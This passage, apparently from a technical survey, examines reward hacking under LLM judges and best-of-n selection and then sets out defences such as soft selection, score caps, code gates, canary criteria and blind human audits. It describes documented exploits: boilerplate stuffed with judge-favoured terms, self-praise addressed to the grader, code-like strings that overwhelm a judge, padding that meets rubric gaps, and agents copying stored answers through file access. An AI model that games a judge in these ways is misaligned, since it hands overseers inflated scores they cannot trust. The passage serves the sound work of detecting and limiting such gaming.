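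The Reddit prompts also show how the wording of a score can decide a comparison. The judge's instructions assign an originality score of zero to any incomplete premise, so a one-line prompt can score zero however original it is, because it leaves most of the plot to the writer. The students had no such rule. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model ratings agree well with people's when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. This is a problem for any loop of this kind, because its judge has to choose among individual candidates at every step.

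### What separates the better loops

| Study | Score used in the loop | Who checked the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | One yes-or-no question | Six co-authors and colleagues, blind | Evolved texts no better than the best of plain sampling |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Rubric marks by the model that rewrites | 23 paid raters | Human marks fell by the last rewrite |
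| Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same | The same | Human marks rose in later rewrites, below the judge's |
| *On Slop*, best of five | One overall choice | The author | Worse than the original |
| *On Slop*, second system | Style detector and narrow critics | The author, blind | About equal to human paragraphs |
| Anderson and colleagues | Contest rules | Four language models | No more creative after more rounds |
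| Yang and colleagues | Three separate marks | GPT-5.2 and four students | More original, less fascinating than MoPS |

The two loops with the clearest gains for readers, StorySpark and the second system in *On Slop*, both kept their criteria separate. A better argument can't make up for worse style in the *On Slop* system, nor can a high mark for completeness make up for a dull idea in StorySpark. The judge also explained which sentence or part the writer should change. Zhao and colleagues took the same approach by splitting a request into separate requirements, though without a human check.

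Narrow criteria aren't enough. The GPT-3.5 judge used a four-item rubric, but readers saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The patent judge also gave separate marks, and some were almost unrelated to the attorney's marks. A separate criterion helps when the judge can recognise the fault and the writer has what it needs to fix it. A missing comma meets both conditions, but a student's shallow account of a real experience fails the second.

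These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and the two most notable ones both concern the text the models were given when they wrote or judged. In the story experiment, hand-picked starting texts raised human ratings by 1.7 points while the automatic score barely changed. In the essay experiment, the judge inside the loop did not give marks close to the human ones, but a copy of it without the history did.

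Extra rounds often helped little. The recipes were no more creative after 30 rounds than after 5, and human marks for GPT-3.5's essays mostly stopped rising after the first rewrite. GPT-4's essays kept improving after that, but nobody has tested more than five rewrites.

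## The forms that gaming takes

The form gaming takes depends on which part of a score it exploits. A check for certain words rewards texts stuffed with those words, an LLM judge may give a higher mark to a text that praises itself, and a rubric doesn't penalize faults it doesn't list.

Most documented cases come from training or from programs that optimise a prompt. Both can make a rare feature common, so a form of gaming that emerges after hundreds of training steps may never appear among the 16 drafts of a best-of-n program.

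### Keywords and default scores

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that improves the instructions for a contract-reviewing AI agent. The agent decides whether a clause breaks a policy, quotes the offending passage and explains its decision. An LLM judge scores the explanation by comparing it with a human reviewer's. Another language model, the optimiser, rewrites the agent's instructions to raise that score.

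The judge was meant to check whether the two explanations meant the same thing, but it gave a lot of weight to particular terms. In one case, it rejected a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing. The optimiser exploited this by telling the agent to add boilerplate full of terms the judge weighted heavily to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects than before.

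The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The groups of test cases that used this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each. Unless Wahi pooled several groups, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two figures come from different numbers of cases. But the judge clearly behaved like a keyword count, even though it was a language model instructed to compare meanings.

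Another of Wahi's programs exploited a rule in the scoring code that counted a missing rating as a 3. The program was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and it kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, so the code recorded a 3 every time. This gave an average error of 0.92 points, compared with 0.96 for the original, so the program chose the broken prompt.

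Best-of-n can fail in the same way without an optimiser. Suppose the code records a 5 out of 10 whenever it can't read the judge's reply, and the drafts for a difficult prompt mostly earn 3 or 4. A draft that makes the judge give an unreadable reply will win.

### Padding and self-praise

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, to follow long and detailed instructions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the model received a reward only if the answer met every criterion. Early in the experiments, the model began to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed". These were useless to the user but made the judge more likely to pass the answer.

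The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One is whether the answer is clean, without oddities such as a long self-evaluation, and the other is whether it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but they provide only a description and sample answers, and don't count how many answers contained self-praise before and after the criteria were added.

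The change is easy to see in the samples for a prompt that asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the extra criteria, the trained model wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it followed each joke with a note to the grader, for example that the joke "mentions the number 5 and incorporates a vegetable, carrots". It then listed the requirements it had met, revised one joke, and repeated the set three more times, breaking off in the middle of the last. The jokes are about equally weak in both versions, so most of the harm comes from the padding.

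He and colleagues also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a sample from training with the original judge, an invitation to a child's party is followed by a count of its exclamation marks and then repeated rewrites. The sample from training with the improved judge is a single tidy invitation that looks free of gaming, but it contains ten exclamation marks when the prompt allowed five.

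### Planting a known preference in a judge

In cases like these, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from gaming and how much from better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known preference in the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

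The clean score comes from an ordinary LLM judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains the planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers can therefore track the two parts separately, although the clean score may reflect the first judge's biases.

The researchers tested four features separately: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about health. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction prompts and the fixed layout on the health prompts. The researchers suspect that these features were so rare in those two settings that the model would have needed more training to find them.

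The exploits also emerged at very different times. On the instruction prompts, the preferred words emerged at about step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Part of the reason seems to be how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, where 1 means no association with quality. The ratio was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. Self-praise mostly came with poor answers at first, so training for quality discouraged it. Six successful runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

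They then gave the trained models separate tests on the same two kinds of task:

| Reward in training | Instruction test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | No exploit emerged |
| Bonus for blessings | No exploit emerged | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

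Gaming always led to worse results than clean training. On the health test, the bonuses for words and blessings erased most of the improvement, while the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training.

### Strings that overload the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a simulated phone. A program compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses an LLM judge for free text such as message content.

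When the researchers used an early version of this program as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In the published example, a normal opening sentence is followed by a jumble of unfinished conditions where the answer should be. The judge passed the message even though it contains no useful information.

This happened in search tasks, where sending the final answer is the only action that counts, so one verdict from the judge decided the whole reward. The researchers write that the strings "overwhelmed" the judge, but they didn't test how. They then added a general check of the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments, though they give no figures for this.

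In an ordinary accuracy test on 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the verifier passed were real successes. But these runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so they would rarely include strings that emerge only when a model trains against the verifier. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the verifier resists such training.

### Judge error and missing criteria

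A score based on a rubric can rise for two bad reasons. The judge may credit a criterion that the text doesn't meet, or the text may meet the criteria but have faults that none of them covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge gave the rewards during training, and a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was used only for evaluation.

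They made two comparisons:

1. To find judge errors, the training judge and the panel marked the same answers against the same rubric. Any difference had to come from the judges.
2. To find missing criteria, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges and answers were the same both times, so any difference had to come from the rubric.

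For the first comparison, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and calculated what share all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak OpenAI model, as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

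The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. If a rubric for the travel kettle required the voltage and the plug type, a description that gave only the voltage would pass.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer left unsaid.
- In 29%, the answer contained something related to the requirement, or merely on the same topic.

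The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. GPT-5.4 was on the panel that identified the errors and also helped to classify them, so the groups partly reflect how it applies the criteria.

The second comparison gave the more striking result. On medical questions, after training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training changed the panel's marks as follows:

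| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Concision | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

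If these shares apply evenly across the weights, the added content raised the score by about 13.4 points out of 100, and the slip lowered it by 0.2. Even answers that failed every criterion of the second kind would have lost only 4.4 points. The model could therefore add claims with little penalty if they were false, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this link a correlation because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

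No humans compared the answers, and judges without a rubric can also be wrong. They might undervalue a long medical answer that a patient would find useful, which could explain some of the lost marks for concision. The loss in factual correctness is harder to explain this way. Across all the training runs, the stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

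### Text unlike the evaluator's training data

An evaluator can also fail because a text is unlike anything in its training data. A clear example comes from a video game experiment that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom, then used an evolutionary algorithm to tune a small controller that played only inside the imitation. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting. The same moves would have failed in the real game, but the imitation was wrong about these situations, which were far from those in its training data.

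Similarly, a reward model learns from ordinary texts but scores any string. The evolved translations full of rare words and invented names show the same failure in text, and the strings in *Gaia2* may be another case, since people rarely write such messages. The game controller had an advantage over most text searches because it could read the imitation's internal state, whereas a program that evolves text usually receives only the scores and perhaps the judge's comments.

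### Which forms best-of-n can select

Best-of-n can select for any feature that appears in ordinary drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts include self-praise, regardless of quality, and self-praise earns the 0.5 bonus that Wang and colleagues used. If the drafts' clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, self-praise appears in about 17% of winners chosen from 4 drafts and about 45% of those chosen from 16. If only one draft in 10,000 included self-praise, it would appear in at most 0.16% of winners chosen from 16, because picking the best of 16 drafts can make a feature at most 16 times as likely.

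Most of the documented cases therefore don't show what best-of-n would do with the same judge. The table gives the closest evidence from experiments that selected or evolved text.

| Form of gaming | Can best-of-n select it? | Closest evidence from selection or evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred keywords | Yes, if some drafts use more of them | Evolved opinion pieces that echoed the phrase used to score them |
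| Padding | Yes | A best-of-5 winner about 70% longer than the original paragraph |
| Self-praise | Yes, if the generator writes it unasked | None in these studies |
| Partly met criteria | Yes | None in these studies |
| Faults missing from the rubric | Yes | Judges with a rubric preferred replacement sections that restated the whole paper |
| Strings that overload the judge | Hardly ever | None in these studies |
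| Text unlike the training data | Hardly ever | Evolved translations with rare words and invented names |

The evidence for padding is a single paragraph, and the replacement sections come from comparisons of two texts, so neither shows how often best-of-n selects a gamed text. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could produce self-praise in 95% of attempts when they asked for it. They didn't report how often ordinary models do so unasked, which is the rate that matters for best-of-n.

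Best-of-n can produce a milder form of keyword gaming, since it may pick the explanation that happens to use the largest number of preferred terms. Putting the same boilerplate in every explanation requires changing the instructions, so an optimiser was needed to produce it.

The last two forms usually need training or mutation. In *Gaia2*, the strings became more complex as training went on, so the model presumably built on simpler ones that had already earned rewards. Reference-free COMET did little harm when it only ranked existing translations, but the nonsense appeared once evolution optimised for the COMET score.

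A search that uses a language model to rewrite its texts probably falls in between. Its rewrites stay grammatical, so it is less likely to produce strings of nonsense. But it can add self-praise in a single step. For instance, if the judge comments that a text doesn't show how it meets a requirement, the writer may add a sentence saying that the text meets it.

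## Ways to limit gaming and to detect it

A developer who suspects gaming can change the rule for picking the winner or the score. Neither change shows whether the texts got better, so the developer also has to check the winners with an evaluator that wasn't used to pick them.

### Trusting the score less

Plain best-of-n returns the top-scoring text even if its lead is tiny or its score is implausibly high. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues test as a remedy, picks at random and gives higher scores better odds. A candidate with score $s_i$ wins with probability

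$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The parameter β controls how much the score matters. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and at very large β the rule is plain best-of-n. For the four kettle descriptions from the first section, the chances are:

| Description | Score | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, with all the facts | 8 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| B: nothing on voltage | 10 | 38.7% | 77.6% |
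| C: one sentence twice over | 9 | 23.5% | 10.5% |
| D: all the facts, then descaling | 9 | 23.5% | 10.5% |

B is the most likely pick at both settings. A traveller would have picked A, but A has the lowest score, so a smaller β raises its chance only by bringing the choice closer to a random draw. Soft selection limits how often a wrong score decides the outcome, but it can't correct the order of the candidates.

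Even that protection depends on the scale of the scores. If an exploit scores 10 and an ordinary text scores 2, the exploit is about 3,000 times as likely to win at β = 1. Converting the scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1 avoids this, because the top text is then at most 2.7 times as likely to win as the bottom one.

Best-of-Poisson, a second rule from the same paper, draws one candidate plus a random number of others, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the top-scoring text. It has only one parameter to set, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for any given average proxy score. But it does not protect against exploits. If one text in 100 is an exploit that always wins, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 candidates returns an exploit about 15% of the time, the same as best-of-16.

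Both rules therefore need a well-chosen setting. HedgeTune, the paper's tuning algorithm, takes texts that have both a proxy score and a trusted quality rating and looks for the setting at which expected quality stops rising. For soft best-of-n, that happens when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true quality},\ \text{proxy rank}) = 0$$

among the texts the program returns. As long as the higher-ranked of these texts are still better on average, a larger β improves the result. Once they are worse on average, a larger β does harm.

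Khalaf and colleagues first tried this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set true quality equal to the proxy score, except among the top scorers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. Even when quality fell only among the top 5%, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% higher quality than plain best-of-n once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. Plain best-of-n with fewer candidates would also have avoided some of that loss.

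In a more realistic test, small reward models served as proxies, and scores from a more established one were treated as true quality. Tuned soft selection reached peak quality without the later decline seen with plain best-of-n. When a proxy was always at odds with quality, the best β was 0, which means ignoring the score. The experiment scored 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts, about ten million in total, which is too many for a human panel to rate. The paper suggests using an LLM judge or a stronger reward model as the trusted source, but the chosen β is then only as good as that source.

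### Choosing at random from the top group

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The program draws N candidates, takes the best ⌈N/M⌉ by proxy score, and returns one of them at random. With 64 candidates and M = 16, it returns one of the top four.

With N candidates, plain best-of-n can make a text up to N times as likely as before, but here the limit is M, however large N is. Sriraman and Block use this to bound the loss in win rate, and their bound doesn't get worse as N grows.

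The earlier example with one exploit in 100 shows the effect. With 64 candidates, plain best-of-n returned an exploit 47% of the time, and expected quality was −0.08. With M = 16, the new rule returns one 16% of the time, and expected quality is 0.84. As the number of candidates grows, quality under the new rule settles at a level that depends on M:

| M | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected quality with very many candidates |
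|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.94 |
| 16 | 16% | 0.89 |
| 64 | 64% | −0.56 |

A badly chosen M is therefore as harmful as a badly chosen n. Plain best-of-n reached 0.80 in this example with only 11 candidates, so even the best M gains little for a lot of extra sampling. The main benefit is that a developer with a good M can add candidates without risking a collapse. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where nobody needs that guarantee.

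They also criticise the rule that Huang and colleagues proposed, which keeps the selected texts close to the generator's own distribution. It can do arbitrarily worse by win rate than choosing from the top group. In experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than that rule or needed fewer samples.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar texts

The rules so far treat all high scores alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify which high scores are suspect, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on.

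Their method, "caution", trains a small network to predict what a reward model computes internally when it reads a text. The training texts are the generator's own ordinary answers, so the network predicts well for familiar texts and badly for strange ones. The program subtracts the prediction error from the score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

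Training the network requires only prompts, because the generator supplies the answers and nobody has to rate them. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on problems with right answers, using a small Llama model as the generator and up to 512 candidates. They trained the network on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the results of choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward.

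| Test | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | With caution, n = 512 | Familiarity only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 candidates, caution scored higher than the reward model alone on all three tests. The paper reports a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but that compares caution's best result at any number of candidates (n) with the reward model's result at 512. With 512 candidates for both, the improvement is 13.4%. On the two harder tests, caution at 512 did worse than the reward model alone at its best n, so developers who had already tuned n would have lowered their scores by switching to caution with 512 candidates.

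More surprisingly, the last column shows that the program did best on the harder tests when it didn't use the reward model at all. Format may be part of the explanation. In one published example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That answer also wasn't in the required format, which most familiar answers follow, so a plain format check might have produced some of the same gain.

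A drawback for prose is that an original story is also unlike the generator's usual output, so a strong penalty would favour the most typical of the sixteen stories. The penalty would also miss common habits. If 5% of ordinary drafts contain self-praise, the network has been trained on plenty of it. Caution looks more useful against rare strings of nonsense, such as the evolved translations full of invented names.

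All of these rules need some trusted ratings, even if only to choose one number:

| Rule | What the developer must set | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | n | Trusted ratings of winners at several values of n |
| Soft best-of-n | n and β | Texts with both a proxy score and a trusted rating |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | The same |
| Random choice from the top group | M | Trusted ratings of returned texts at several values of M |
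| Caution | λ | Prompts to train the network, and trusted ratings to choose λ |

### Averaging several scorers

If the score is at fault, a developer can average the scores from several reward models, together called an ensemble. According to the titles of two papers that Yu and colleagues cite, ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization" (Coste and others, 2023) and "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (Eisenstein and others, 2023).

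Averaging removes only the errors that the scorers don't share. Suppose k scorers each have an error with variance σ², and a share ρ of that variance comes from errors they all make together. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example with as much noise as signal, best-of-16 improved quality by 1.25 points. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise that to 1.58. If the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging four gives only 1.39, and adding more can't raise the gain above 1.44.

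The same is true of exploits. If a text with a quality of −2 scores 10 with one scorer and −2 with three others, its average is 1, and it usually loses to the best of 15 ordinary texts. If it scores 10 with all four, its average is still 10, so averaging gives no protection. Taking the lowest of the four scores would give more protection against a text that exploits only one scorer, but it would also reject any good text that a single scorer rates too low.

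An ensemble works best if its members fail in different ways. In machine translation, adding a word-overlap metric to two neural ones prevented most of the damage that one neural metric caused alone. Judges from different companies may still share biases. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were both biased toward machine-written academic prose, and averaging their verdicts would keep that bias. Averaging also multiplies the number of scoring calls. With 64 candidates and four judges, a program makes 256 calls per prompt.

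### Caps, gates and frozen passages

A search can raise a composite score by improving only its easiest component. In AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary system, a language model rewrites programs to raise a score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if this score is a weighted sum of three components, the system may raise one that is easy to improve without improving the other two. Google advises lowering that component's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

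A cap is a more targeted remedy. The component counts in full up to a threshold and adds nothing beyond it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i, t_i)$$

In the earlier example of three answers to a question, the polished answer got 3 for accuracy and 10 for both relevance and clarity, and won with the highest mean. If each criterion is capped at 8, its mean drops from 7.7 to 6.3 because marks above 8 no longer offset its errors, and the accurate answer wins with 7.3. If the cap is 7, though, the accurate answer ties with the adequate one. Choosing the threshold therefore requires ratings that show where a higher mark stops meaning a better text. A cap also doesn't prevent gaming below the threshold.

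For rules that a text must not break, Google recommends a much larger penalty and, if the system still breaks them, a statement in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. The model can ignore that statement. To enforce the rule, the scoring code has to reject any solution that breaks it, which makes the rule a gate.

Wahi built gates of this kind into a program that improves prompts. One language model proposes a change and another reviews it, but first ordinary code checks that the change is small, that it contains no instruction for the agent to read files, and that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection by the code. After the change, the program runs the tests again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

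In about 50 rounds of revision, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that passed both the code and the reviewing model but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change was evidently a poor way to predict its effect. The count may be slightly too high, because it includes the broken prompt that won through a default rating of 3, which only a human audit caught.

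These gates use very few tokens compared with the tests. In the one run for which Wahi has full figures, the models that diagnosed, wrote and reviewed the changes used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. Rejecting a bad change before the tests therefore saves nearly all the tokens that round would have used.

A developer can also put part of a text out of reach. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, evolve prompts that consist of separate blocks and mark some of them, such as safety clauses, as frozen. The search can't produce a version in which a frozen block has changed. Length is a different matter, because extra words may be worth having, so the program charges for them:

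$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{length}}{\text{original length}}-1\right)$$

With λ = 0.1, a prompt that doubles in length has to gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy to be worth keeping.

In a test designed to reward dropping protected clauses, methods without frozen blocks dropped them and scored higher. SPLICE kept the clauses word for word, but Acharya and colleagues caution that "frozen text is not frozen behavior", because changes elsewhere in a prompt can alter what a clause does. The kettle shop could freeze the sentence about voltage so that no rewrite would drop it, but a later sentence could still claim that the kettle works anywhere in the world.

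### When another component makes things worse

When developers discover gaming, they can add another component to the score. This worked when researchers added a criterion against self-praise, but each new component can also be gamed.

Suppose each component of a sum has its own exploit, which appears in one draft in 200 and raises the total enough to win. If the sum has one component, best-of-16 returns a draft containing an exploit 8% of the time, and if it has six, 38% of the time. Capping each component's score reduces the risk, because an exploit that can add only a point or two to the total will not beat every text without one. Passing a gate earns no points, so there is less to gain from exploiting it, but each gate rejects some good texts.

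A new component of the score is worth adding if it catches a fault that has appeared in past winners and that the existing components miss. The developer can test this by rescoring a few dozen of them with and without the new component. If the ranking changes mostly among texts that people rated equally good, the component mainly adds another target for gaming.

### Updating the evaluator during the search

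A score that is accurate at the start of a search can become inaccurate as the search moves to different texts. In an example from biology, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, trained a model on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein to predict how brightly variants glow, then used a search to optimise the prediction. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

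Janus, their remedy, updates the evaluator as the search runs. They tested it on five design tasks in science and engineering, where a single real evaluation can take hours. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several small programs that estimate how good a design is.
2. Janus fits these estimators to the real results so far and favours those that best identify the top designs.
3. The estimators rank new designs, and the most promising go to a real evaluation.
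4. Only designs that pass the real evaluation can become parents of later ones.
5. The new results go back into step 2.

On average, Janus used 59.1% fewer real evaluations than a comparable search to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The comparable search used real evaluations throughout, so the result shows that Janus saves money but doesn't measure its resistance to gaming. Step 4 protects against gaming, because a design that the estimators overrate wastes one evaluation and goes no further.

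For text, a human rating could serve as the real evaluation. A program might have a judge rank 200 rewrites, have people read the top ten, and allow only the ones they like into the next generation. Nobody appears to have tested this on prose. Scores from different rounds would also be hard to compare, because the judge would keep changing.

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, instead freeze the judge before the search begins. They first evolve the judge, a program that extracts evidence, calls a language model and adjusts the resulting score, on clothes-shopping tasks with known results. The frozen judge then guides the evolution of a shopping agent on other kinds of product, where the search has no access to the true results.

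The researchers ran each version five times and tested the final agents on new tasks. These are the results for searches that began with a basic agent:

| Who scored the candidates | Mean true reward | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| The judge tuned on known results | 0.79 | 50.6% |

The tuned judge's lead over the fixed rubric is large compared with the variation between runs. When the search began with an agent already optimised for clothes, the lead shrank to 0.03 (0.70 against 0.67), which could be chance. The model that wrote the candidates was the worst judge of them, which is a good reason to use different models for writing and judging.

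Conditions were favourable because the same rule scored purchases of clothes and other products. A judge tuned on human ratings of kettle descriptions might carry over to toasters, but short stories would need a different set of ratings.

### Fifteen cases are too few

Tuning a judge on labelled examples can also make the judge look better than it is. Wahi wanted a judge that would rate software from 1 to 5 as expert reviewers do. After tuning on 15 examples, the judge matched the expert rating exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it agreed with the reference ratings on only 51.9%.

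The true gap is probably wider, because the 54 seem to include the original 15. If so, the judge matched 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of the drop may be because experts rated only the first 15, while a language model tuned to imitate the experts rated the other 39. The paper also gives the size of the tuning set as 10 in one place. Still, a drop from 80% to 41% is unlikely to be chance alone, and would be expected if the tuning had fitted the peculiarities of a few examples.

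Rewriting the rubric didn't help. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, added limits for known faults and asked the judge to verify its work, but agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. He then kept the rubric the same but had the judge write its reasons before its rating instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. That is five more matches out of 54 than after the rewrites, and three more than at the start, so the effect could be small. It also may not generalize, since training a judge to reason first lowered its accuracy on short stories.

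### Checks that can reveal gaming

The simplest check is to have the same judge score the winner again. The new score removes the part that was luck, but it keeps any consistent error, such as a bias toward padding.

Testing the system on new prompts has the same limitation. Wahi set aside 19 of 100 test cases that the search never saw. After one revision, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 on these 19. He considers this good evidence of a general improvement. However, the 10.5 points represent only two cases and, more importantly, a prompt that fills every answer with terms that the judge scores highly would raise both figures equally. New prompts can show whether an improvement carries over to other tasks, but a different evaluator is needed to confirm that it is real.

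Google Cloud also recommends validating winners on held-out data after the search, and keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't access. The guidance gives no measurements of how well either works. For text, hiding the score would mean withholding the judge's prompt and comments from the writer. That has a drawback, since a judge's comments accounted for about two fifths of the gain when researchers evolved code for charts. A compromise is to pass on comments about specific faults without revealing the rubric or the weights.

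A judge from another model family can serve as an inexpensive held-out evaluator for thousands of texts. If its ratings of the winners differ from the first judge's, something is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models can share the same errors, as the neural translation metrics did.

Wahi also accidentally discovered a test for copied answers. Some agents with file access got a perfect score on 47 contract questions by finding and copying stored answers. Without that access, they passed 68.1%. One reference answer nonsensically treated a full stop as a serious breach of policy. No agent could have given that answer without copying it, so the perfect score revealed the copying. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose and calls them canaries.

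A rubric can also include a canary criterion. The kettle shop could add "describes the built-in radio" for a kettle that has no radio, and exclude that criterion from the total score. If descriptions start to meet it, either the judge is crediting things that aren't there or the writer is inventing them.

### How many human comparisons are enough

The most direct check is to show people a selected text and an unselected one, without saying which is which, and ask which is better. The unselected text must be a random output from the same generator and prompt.

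Smaller effects take more comparisons to detect. The margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points with 50 comparisons, 10 with 100, and 4 with 600. In the earlier example with ordinary noise, the best of 16 truly beat a fresh draft 83% of the time, which 50 comparisons would easily detect. The estimate for stories that a reward model chose from 64 was only 54%, and confirming a lead that small takes around 600 comparisons.

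*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of attempts to get web pages cited in AI-generated answers, recommends repeating a noisy measurement until the margin of error is small enough. Stopping as soon as the result looks good is riskier because it selects for lucky scores.

### A minimal audit

The following audit suits a program that uses best-of-n on short texts. It needs 50 prompts and about five hours of reading, if each comparison takes two minutes.

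1. Before the run, fix the score and write down what would count as failure. Set aside the 50 prompts and make sure that nobody has used them to tune the judge.
2. Test the score on deliberately bad texts, such as shuffled sentences, a false fact, a repeated paragraph and a line of self-praise. Send the judge an unreadable reply as well, to confirm that the program records an error and not a middling mark.
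3. Generate 65 drafts for each prompt. Find the winner among the first 4, the first 16 and the first 64, and keep the 65th as the unselected sample. One set of drafts then covers three values of n.
4. Score the winners again with the same judge, and then with a judge from another model family. A drop in the first check indicates luck, and a further drop in the second suggests that the original judge has a consistent bias.
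5. Have people compare each winner with the unselected draft, in random order and without labels. This makes 150 comparisons, 50 for each n.
6. Plot the human win rate against n, next to the proxy score. If the proxy keeps rising while the win rate falls, the program is past the point of overoptimisation.
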